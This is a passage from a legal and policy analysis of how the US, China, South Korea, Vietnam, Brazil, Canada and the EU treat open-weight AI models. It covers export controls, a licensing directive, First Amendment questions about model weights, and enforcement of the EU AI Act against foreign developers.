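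The order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. It also disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance approval for developing or distributing models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

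At a closed White House meeting on 4 August, officials told leading AI companies that the testing framework under this order would exclude open-weight models. Press reports differ on whose models the officials meant. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources, says the exclusion covers open-weight models that Chinese rivals are developing. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says it covers open-weight models made by US companies.

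The White House had no plans to publish the framework at the time, and no official text has surfaced to settle the question. The exclusion most likely covers all open-weight models, and each report described half of it. Elsewhere in its article, The Straits Times refers to a decision to exempt open-weight models in general.

Under the exclusion, the government does not ask for early access to these models through the framework. This removes no legal duty, because the programme is voluntary. The government can still test the models in other ways, as the US institute CAISI did with Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights.

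The exclusion makes some sense for an open model that trails the frontier, since the government may have tested closed models of similar ability months earlier. But those tests show little about how easily someone can remove the open model's safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, rejected a regulatory regime, saying it would be out of date within 48 hours. He also said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

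### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

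The directive's legal basis is disputed because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, and it is unclear whether access to a hosted model counts as an export.

The directive worked immediately, whatever its legal merits, because every user depended on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, it could still have closed its own service, but anyone with a copy could have kept running the models. The department would also have had a weaker legal case, because the regulations generally do not cover published software.

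This gives the government more power over closed models than over equally capable open ones. The developer of a hosted model risks losing its whole business overnight, while an open developer risks losing only its hosted service and future versions. Frequent use of this power would make open release more attractive, though few companies would give away their best model just to avoid a directive.

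### Proposals to restrict Chinese open models

Most federal proposals against open models have targeted Chinese developers. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate the American and Chinese AI industries. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) said the bill could effectively ban DeepSeek's models in the United States. Congress has not passed it.

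The next proposal used the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that generally cannot receive goods or technology under US export control without a licence. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

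A listing restricts what a company can receive from the United States, but it does not by itself stop Americans from using what the company gives away. For example, the department listed Z.ai in January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu, but Hugging Face, an American company, could still run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware in July 2026.

After Moonshot announced K3 that month, officials reportedly revived the idea of banning Chinese models altogether. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, critics in Trump's circle included David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, who accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An essay in Lawfare notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230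 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions.

Bessent was considering blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. Their effect on an open model would depend partly on its licence. If Moonshot were sanctioned, a large American host that needs a commercial agreement with it to offer K3 could not sign one. A company using a model under the MIT licence has nothing to sign or pay, so it is less clear what sanctions would forbid. The main US sanctions statute also bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials". Courts relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether model weights are informational materials.

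As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have imposed a general ban, sanctioned a major Chinese open-weight developer or added DeepSeek or Moonshot to the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no listings over distillation as of mid-October. That month the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over stolen trade secrets, but they were connected to a former Google engineer. In November the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, which it suspected of diverting chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

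The government has taken two narrower measures that affect open models. On 20 October, the Department of Homeland Security published an order that requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them. National security systems are under separate rules, and agencies can ask for exceptions. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June.

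The order also covers other companies' products if they were "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) predicts that this will discourage companies that want federal contracts from using DeepSeek's open models for any purpose.

The department's reasons fit DeepSeek's app much better than its published weights. It warned that DeepSeek collects personal data, stores it in China and might pass on what federal employees type. None of this happens when an American contractor runs the weights on its own isolated servers. The order also warns that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Possible hidden behaviour in the weights would be a better reason to cover self-hosted copies, but the government would need to test the models to support that concern.

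China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said it stretched the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The second measure restricts computing power. Under a Commerce rule in force since 19 November, US suppliers need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. If each chip is twice as fast as an H100 and runs at the efficiency the European Commission assumes in its guidelines, 330 of them would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations. That speed is enough for fine-tuning but far too slow for training a flagship model.

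The rule may already be delaying new releases. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule and might slip into 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Both forecasts rely on unnamed sources, and some operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission for services they already provide.

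Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, and that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on domestic alternatives. The rule does nothing about K3 or other models whose weights are already public, but it can delay a new model whatever its licence, which a ban on downloads could not do.

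### Whether weights are speech

A federal law that required a licence before publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The argument against such a law runs as follows:

1. Publishing computer code can be speech.
2. Model weights are speech in the same sense.
3. A law that requires official permission before people may speak is a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow.
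4. A licensing requirement for published weights is therefore presumptively unconstitutional.

The first premise has good support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which was also about export controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

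Defenders of First Amendment protection for model weights point to the expression that the weights contain and produce. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of human expression and have a claim to be "pure speech", so restrictions on them would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues for protecting outputs on the grounds that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails.

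Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's outputs are not protected speech. It gives the example of a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle, which is not a message from anyone at OpenAI, since everyone there may disagree with it. The law professor Peter Salib also denies that outputs are protected speech, but he thinks the First Amendment still gives some protection to tools that help people speak or listen, as it does to loudspeakers.

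Salib's comparison fits weights better than the comparison with source code, because hardly anyone learns an idea by reading a weights file, but millions of people use models to write and find information. His comparison also leaves room for regulation, since courts usually apply a more lenient test to rules about what a tool does than to rules about what someone says. A requirement to check whether the largest models can help with biological weapons before they are released could survive under that test, while a rule against models that express certain political views would almost certainly fail.

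A ban on Chinese models would also raise a First Amendment problem. Moonshot, operating in Beijing, has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to use K3 could invoke their own right to receive information from abroad, which the Supreme Court recognised in a 1965 case about communist propaganda sent by mail. The government would probably cite the Court's 2025 decision upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. But the Court relied on TikTok's collection of data about Americans, and a downloaded model can run without sending any data to China.

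The third premise also has exceptions. The Supreme Court has accepted some licensing systems, such as those for films, if the censor must decide quickly and go to court to block a film. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime anyway. For open weights, that could mean narrow technical criteria, a fixed deadline for decisions and prompt review by a judge. A developer could then challenge a refusal before its model was out of date, and the government could still block a dangerous model before its weights were released.

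## Open-source provisions in other countries

Few countries outside the EU and the United States have laws on AI models, and the laws in force hardly mention open source. Most clauses on open source are in bills and in drafts by legal scholars. China deserves the most attention because its laboratories publish most of the leading open-weight models. Its domestic rules depend on who offers a service to the public. In October 2026, its government proposed export controls that directly address open release.

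### China's rules for public services

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have no open-source clause. The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued them in July 2023. Article 2 applies the rules to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service there.

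A developer that only uploads a weights file is therefore probably outside the Measures, although they don't address this case. Once it offers the public in China a chatbot or paid API access, it becomes a provider. It must then use lawfully obtained training data, act on illegal content and, if the service could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 9 also makes it responsible, as a producer of online content, for what the service generates.

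A start-up that downloads Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and builds a public chatbot with it has the same duties. Article 7 requires the start-up to use a base model from a lawful source, but Z.ai does not become responsible for the chatbot just by publishing the weights. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee went further in a technical document, telling providers to build only on base models filed with the authorities. This gave developers a reason to file a model even if they did not plan to offer a service themselves. A national standard has since superseded the document.

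The exclusion in Article 2 helps universities and companies with internal tools more than it helps the leading laboratories. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all serve the Chinese public, so they have to comply with the Measures. Some of the effects of training models to satisfy China's content rules probably remain in the weights that people download abroad.

### The scholars' drafts

China does not appear to have adopted a general AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on supporting AI research and strengthening safety supervision, but the article does not mention open models.

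Legal scholars have written more specific proposals, which have no legal force. The best known is the Model Law, from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Its 2024 version would free people from liability if they give away components for AI development under open-source terms and prominently explain what the components do and what risks they carry. People who give away a whole AI system or model could have their liability reduced or removed, but only if they can show that their compliance system met national standards and that they took suitable safety measures.

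The Model Law would protect developers from liability if they can document their precautions. This is almost the reverse of the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act, which exempts developers from paperwork and leaves liability to other laws. Open developers would have a stronger reason to test their models, since they would lose the protection if they skipped the tests, but a small team might not be able to afford the compliance system. The Model Law would also require permits for AI on a "negative list" of higher-risk technologies, and open release would not by itself remove a model from that list.

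A rival draft from March 2024, by scholars including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, would place extra duties on "critical AI". This category includes foundation models above certain levels of computing power, size or use, so it could cover a powerful open model.

### From reported talks to draft export controls

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* relays that the talks covered closed and open-weight models, tighter limits on who may invest in AI start-ups, and punishing leaks of proprietary AI under national security law. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who did not know whether or when restrictions would come.

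Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* pointed out that withdrawing published models would have no practical effect, so any effective restriction had to come before release. The Chinese government already had the power to impose one, so its inaction until then suggested that officials did not consider the risks serious enough to act. Uren thought this would change as models became better at hacking, because a government so fond of control would not long tolerate powerful models with easily removed safeguards.

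On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The July 2025 edition, in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), had added battery manufacturing technologies. The new proposal would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

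- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October. The largest training run had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the size threshold, which catches models trained with little compute for their size. ChinaTalk notes that a developer could avoid the size threshold by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters.

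The ranking condition is much vaguer. The draft names no ranking organisation, and a model could meet the condition by placing in the top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or worldwide usage. A cheap and popular model could therefore need a licence even if it is much less capable than the leading models.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking conditions as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. This seems to merge two entries in the draft. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, explains that models trained on important data would need a licence under a separate entry, whatever their size. That entry has exceptions, such as for data lawfully available to the public,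 but a model they cover may still need a licence because of its size or ability.

### How the draft treats open release

The draft's controls do not cover AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so anyone could keep sharing K3's published weights. Moonshot might still need a licence to send unpublished checkpoints or training code abroad, because publishing one part of a model does not put the rest in the public domain.

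A new open release is different because its weights are not yet public when the developer decides to publish them. The ministry promises automatic licences for these releases. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a state-media account of the ministry's statement in Global Times, describes these licences as letting exports proceed upon registration. If the ministry keeps its promise, it will learn of major open releases in advance but will rarely stop them. The withdrawn American Diffusion Rule also exempted published weights, but it did not require developers to tell the government before publishing.

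However, automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, which a company may export with permission, and not for prohibited ones, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The prohibited list includes AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A general-purpose model with these abilities might fall under this entry, in which case its developer could not lawfully publish it worldwide. The exclusion for public technology would not apply, since it covers only technology that is already public.

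Under the draft, foreigners could use a restricted Chinese model through an API, an app or a lightweight version on their own device without this counting as an export. Installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, but automatic licences would be available if the Chinese company owns the cloud. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department had demanded a licence for foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's hosted models.

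None of the published explanations defines "open source". The exclusion depends on whether technology is in the public domain, meaning publicly available, so K3's commercial licence should not matter for weights that are already online. A future model under K3's terms might not qualify for the automatic licence if the ministry used a strict definition of open source, although the ministry's stated aim of supporting an open ecosystem suggests a looser one.

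### Registration and what followed

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately on 16 October. Companies must now register before exporting any of the 40 listed technologies, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. It applies when a company sells technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal says this includes licensing model weights, and that registration is separate from the proposed export licence.

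Open release does not fit these categories neatly because a developer that uploads weights has no particular buyer. But ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Early practice also suggests that the system covers them. On 22 October, an account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly, and the cases of two large companies are weak evidence of how it will treat a small laboratory.

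Developers seem to be adapting. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. The draft may have contributed to these decisions, but it can't explain all of the caution. Z.ai had already carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, and Alibaba had kept a top model closed in the spring, which Transpacifica attributed to company strategy.

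ChinaTalk argues that the draft may also lead companies to rush out large models before the rules become final, since models that are already public would be exempt. This could reduce testing before release. Automatic licences weaken the incentive to rush, but only for companies that trust the ministry to keep granting them.

The public could comment until 15 November. Akin still described the rules as a proposal on 20 November, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects uncertainty for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen. These companies can keep the weights they already have, but the rules could affect their access to future releases. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, attributes China's influence over countries that adopt its models to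 this need for the next version.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has no open-source exemption, so open developers have the same duties as closed ones. It covers companies that develop and provide AI as well as companies that use other people's AI in their products. The strictest duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet further criteria. Their developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Most open models are exempt from these duties because they fall below the compute threshold, which is set in the Act's decree.

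The Act does not address open source, which is harmless for developers for now because hardly any open model comes close to the threshold. It would become a problem for the developer of the first open model to reach the threshold, because the Act does not explain how developers should manage risks in copies they no longer control.

Other duties apply to companies that offer AI products. A company that offers a generative AI service must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label the service's output, even if it built the service on a free model. The developer who published the weights does not provide the service to those users. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

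### Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three risk levels and places most duties on providers who put a system on the market under their own name and on the organisations that deploy it. It does not appear to exempt open-source models. Publishing weights alone should trigger few duties, since the law concentrates on finished systems, but a company that turns the weights into a high-risk medical product has the same duties as one that uses a closed model.

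Under the law's compensation rule, if a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone operated it properly, the deployer compensates the victim and can recover the money from the provider or developer if they have agreed to this. A hospital that buys a closed system can negotiate such an agreement, but one that downloads a free model usually has only a licence that disclaims all liability, so it would probably bear the whole cost.

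Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is closer to the EU's approach. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it was still before the Chamber of Deputies in early 2026. The Senate's version sets additional duties for general-purpose systems with systemic risk, including testing and a summary of the training data. It seems to let regulators simplify the rules for free and open technology outside the higher-risk categories, but it does not exempt open models outright. Regulators would have to decide what counts as open. The bill mostly leaves compensation for harm to existing consumer and civil law, so releasing a model under a free licence would not determine who has to pay.

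### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, but the government's 2023 guidance explained how it would have treated open models. A researcher who published a model as open-source software would not have had the duties that came with making an AI system available, because a model alone is not a complete system. Anyone who released a complete high-impact system would have had those duties, even if the system was free.

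The distinction is simple and requires no test of licences or revenue. It works less well for large language models, which need little more than standard software to become usable chatbots. Later in 2023, the responsible minister proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems and reduced the protection for open models.

### Enacted laws, bills and guidance compared

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of open source | Rule for powerful models | Who has the main duties |
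|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | In force | No clause | None | Whoever offers the service to the public |
| China, export catalogue | Draft, with registration in force | Public technology excluded, automatic licences promised for new releases, no definition | Licence above thresholds for compute, size or ranking | The exporter |
| China, Model Law | Scholars' draft | Less or no liability for free and open-source AI, on conditions | Permit for AI on the negative list | Developers and providers |
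| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force | No clause | Safety duties from 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria | Developers and companies that use AI in products |
| Vietnam, AI law | In force | No apparent exemption | Duties depend on the system's risk | Providers and deployers |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Bill, last confirmed pending in early 2026 | Simplified rules seem possible | Additional duties for systemic risk | Developers, distributors and deployers |
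| Canada, guidance on the AI and Data Act | Guidance on a lapsed bill | Model alone not covered | Complete high-impact systems covered | Whoever makes the system available |

Brazil's bill and China's export draft give openness less weight as models become more powerful, as the EU does. However, the compute thresholds in South Korea and China match California's 10^26 FLOP rather than the EU's figure. The size and ranking tests are unique to China and cover current open models that a compute threshold alone would miss.

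None of the countries covered here has copied the European Commission's detailed test of licences and monetisation. The clause in K3's licence that disqualifies Moonshot from the EU exemption makes no difference under South Korea's Act or China's Interim Measures, because neither has an exemption for open-source developers.

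## Models released from abroad

The AI Act applies to Chinese, American and other foreign developers once they make a model available in the EU, even if they have no office there. Enforcement is harder against these developers, because the European Commission can fine a company anywhere but may be unable to collect the fine outside the EU.

### When an upload falls under the Act

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Under Recital 97, direct downloads are one way to do this. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to a public repository is the provider, and the company running the repository is not. So when Z.ai posts a model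 on Hugging Face, Z.ai is responsible for meeting the provider's duties.

The Act doesn't define commercial activity. The Commission refers to its Blue Guide, a general manual on EU product law, for the meaning of "placing on the market". Under the guide, supplying a product is a commercial activity if it happens in a business context, which depends partly on how regularly the supplier does so and what they intend. Non-profits can meet this test, but hobbyists who occasionally give something away normally don't. Few hobbyists would need this exception anyway, because reaching the Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models costs roughly $110,000 at $2 an hour for an H100 chip.

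The Act covers only commercial releases, and its open-source exemption requires that the provider not monetise the model. These conditions are compatible because a release can be commercial without being monetised. For example, a laboratory that gives away its weights to attract customers for its paid API is doing business, even though nobody has to pay for the model.

It is less clear when a worldwide download is available "on the Union market". For products sold online, the test in EU law is whether the seller targets people in the EU, and a website that Europeans can merely open is not enough. The Commission's repository example does not mention targeting. A Chinese laboratory that published an English model card on Hugging Face and sold API access to European companies would struggle to deny that it was targeting the EU. It would have a better case if it posted the weights only on a Chinese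 site, with instructions in Chinese.

### Models that arrive inside a product

A developer can become a provider in the EU without offering its model there. For example, an American developer might supply a model to a Canadian company, which builds a translation app with it and sells the app in France. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is. The American developer is then the provider of the model, and the Canadian company is responsible for the app.

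The developer can avoid this by excluding the distribution and use of its model on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into products intended for the EU. If the Canadian company sells its app in France anyway, it becomes the provider of the model as well as the app.

The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act. Otherwise, a developer could supply its model only to customers abroad, who could then bring it into the EU without anyone being responsible for it.

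However, the rule does not fit the Act's definition of a provider very well. A provider is someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The American developer did not bring the model to France, and the Canadian company that did neither developed it nor had it developed. Either could challenge a fine on this ground, and the Court of Justice would have to decide. The Commission could reply that recital 97 also applies the rules for models to models inside systems, and that these rules would have little effect on imported models if nobody counted as their provider.

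The rule can also affect who gets the August 2027 deadline for older models. If an American developer released a model in 2024 but it first reached the EU in a product in 2026, the developer would apparently get no extra time.

### Licences that exclude the EU

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. The exclusion covers both Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025, since both are multimodal. Meta announced this approach in 2024 and blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*.

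Meta excludes European licensees, but its policy lets people in the EU use products that contain the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company based outside the EU may sell such products there, and may even have employees in its EU office work on them. To qualify for the Commission's exception, a developer must rule out this kind of integration. If a Korean company built a product on Llama 4 and sold it in Germany, Meta would therefore be the model's provider.

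The main contract makes the exclusion even less clear. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* grants "worldwide" rights and names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the licensor for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. This may not contradict the exclusion, since Norway and Switzerland are outside the EU. But readers have to consult a separate policy to learn that most of the Europeans who deal with the Irish company have no rights to the model.

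Tencent (2025) went much further. The licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 opens by stating in capital letters that it does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Users may distribute the model only outside these places, and may not use it or display its output inside them. Anyone who passes the model on must bind the recipients to rules, the first of which forbids use in the excluded territories. This wording almost certainly meets the Commission's test.

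A licence clause that prohibits distribution and use in the EU may not be enough if Europeans can still download the weights. The Commission's exception is for models first supplied outside the EU. If people in Paris can download a model on the day of its release, the developer has arguably supplied it in the EU that day. The developer could answer that the Act requires supply "for distribution or use" on the EU market, and that the licence prohibited both. The Commission's guidelines do not settle the point.

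Developers can easily back up a licence clause by blocking downloads. On a test page called *gated*, the Hugging Face employee CharlieBoyer blocked access from the EU with one line of settings. Meta used such a block for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the notice that European visitors saw.

A developer that uses both the clause and the block has a strong case, even if some Europeans get around the block. It cannot control every copy. Red Hat, for example, published compressed versions of Llama 4 on the same site (Red Hat AI, *Llama 4 Quantized*). A developer that leaves its own download link open takes a greater risk, because blocking it would have taken almost no effort.

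The clause makes some Europeans hesitate even without a block on access. In *Hunyuan License?*, a forum post about Tencent's video generator, Arunderan asked whether someone in the EU could use the model at all or publish the videos made with it.

### Excluding Europe and the open-source exemption

A licence that excludes the EU cannot be free and open-source in the Commission's sense, because it shuts people out by country. Tencent's licence would also fail because it requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get separate permission and bars everyone from using the model's output to improve a competing model.

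This hardly matters to a developer whose exclusion works, because it has no provider duties to be exempted from. It matters more to Meta, which probably remains the provider of Llama 4 and cannot use the exemption because of the license's clause about companies with 700 million users. Meta describes the Llama terms as a "bespoke commercial license".

It matters most to an integrator that takes the developer's place. Since the model is not open source, the integrator would have to write the full technical documentation and publish a summary of training data that it never saw. The integrator could hardly do either properly without the developer's help.

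The substitute rule should mostly apply to companies that ignore the licence, and serve as a warning to others. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU, an integrator that sells a product there is usually already breaking the licence. If the developer gives the integrator special permission, the exclusion is no longer so clear, and the developer may become the provider after all.

These exclusions seem to be getting less common. Meta released its multimodal model Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without territorial limits, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Tencent released an early version of its Hy3 language model under its own community licence, according to its *Hy3 preview*, but released the final version under Apache 2.0. On the page for Tencent's *Hy3*, a user from the EU thanked the company for listening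 to feedback and removing the "EU license blocks".

Meta and Tencent now have duties in the EU for these models, but the licence no longer prevents them from using the open-source exemption. Meta may still lose the exemption for Muse Glimmer, which it distilled from its larger Muse model, because the Commission could treat the two as a single model if Muse presents a systemic risk.

### A Chinese laboratory and a Polish firm

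Suppose a Chinese laboratory with no EU office posts a model's weights on Hugging Face, where anyone in Europe can download them. A Polish firm runs the model on its own servers, without modifying it, and sells a customer-service chatbot based on it. The laboratory is the provider of the model and the Polish firm is the provider of the chatbot. The table shows how their duties depend on the model and its licence.

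| Model | The laboratory's duties | The Polish firm's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, no systemic risk | Copyright policy, summary of training content, cooperation with authorities | Those for its chatbot, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine |
| Open-weight but not open-source, no systemic risk | The same, plus technical documentation, information for integrators and an EU representative | Those for its chatbot |
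| Systemic risk, under any licence that allows use in the EU | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission and the four duties in Article 55 | Those for its chatbot |
| Any model whose licence and download page effectively exclude the EU | None as a provider | Those for its chatbot and for the model, except appointing a representative |

In the first three cases, the Polish firm does not take over the laboratory's duties if the laboratory ignores them. This is sensible because a small software company could not test a frontier model for systemic risks. But the firm's business depends on a model that the Commission might later restrict, so before building the chatbot it should check whether the laboratory has at least published a training summary.

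If the summary is missing, the Polish firm can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a reporting channel for companies in this position. These companies may not use it much, since a successful complaint could leave them without the model their product runs on.

In the last case, the Polish firm would have to bypass the block, for example by using a copy from another site. The Commission's rule describes an integrator that received the model outside the EU, but the result would presumably be the same here. If the model presented a systemic risk, the Polish firm would also have to meet the duties in Article 55, which it almost certainly could not do.

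### Enforcing the Act outside the EU

The Commission has the same formal powers over a Chinese laboratory as over a French one. Open weights make its power to test models easier to use, because the AI Office can download the model and test it without the laboratory's help. But the office still needs the laboratory to answer questions about training data and copyright.

The provider of an exempt model does not need an EU representative, so the AI Office may have nobody inside the EU to contact. This is a minor problem as long as the model really is exempt, because the training summary is public and the provider has few other documents to hand over.

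Each laboratory initially decides for itself whether its licence qualifies for the exemption and whether its training compute is below the threshold. If it gets either wrong, it may have no representative when the Commission has the most questions. Moonshot, for example, needs a representative for Kimi K3 because of the model's licence alone. The lack of a representative is easy to prove. Mätzler, whose firm sells representation services, says the first information requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have appointed one.

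The Act limits fines to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, which includes most start-ups. For Z.ai, that would have been more than a third of its 2024 revenue.

National courts in the EU enforce fines that the Commission imposes on companies, but courts elsewhere generally do not collect penalties for foreign governments. For example, data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, about €90 million in total, but as far as is publicly known it has not paid. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU data protection law applies to it.

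Some open-weight developers are easier for the EU to regulate because they want to earn money in Europe. Sharma says Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business, and cites reports that Moonshot's API revenue has tripled since it released K3. To the extent that these customers are in the EU, the developers risk losing income there if they don't comply. A laboratory that only posts weights and sells nothing in Europe has much less reason to comply, although the Commission could try to act against the sites that host its models.

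The Commission has begun to treat Chinese developers as subject to the Act. In October 2026, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that several Chinese companies had received binding information requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes her as saying that questions on safety went to about 10 companies and questions on copyright and training data to about 20.

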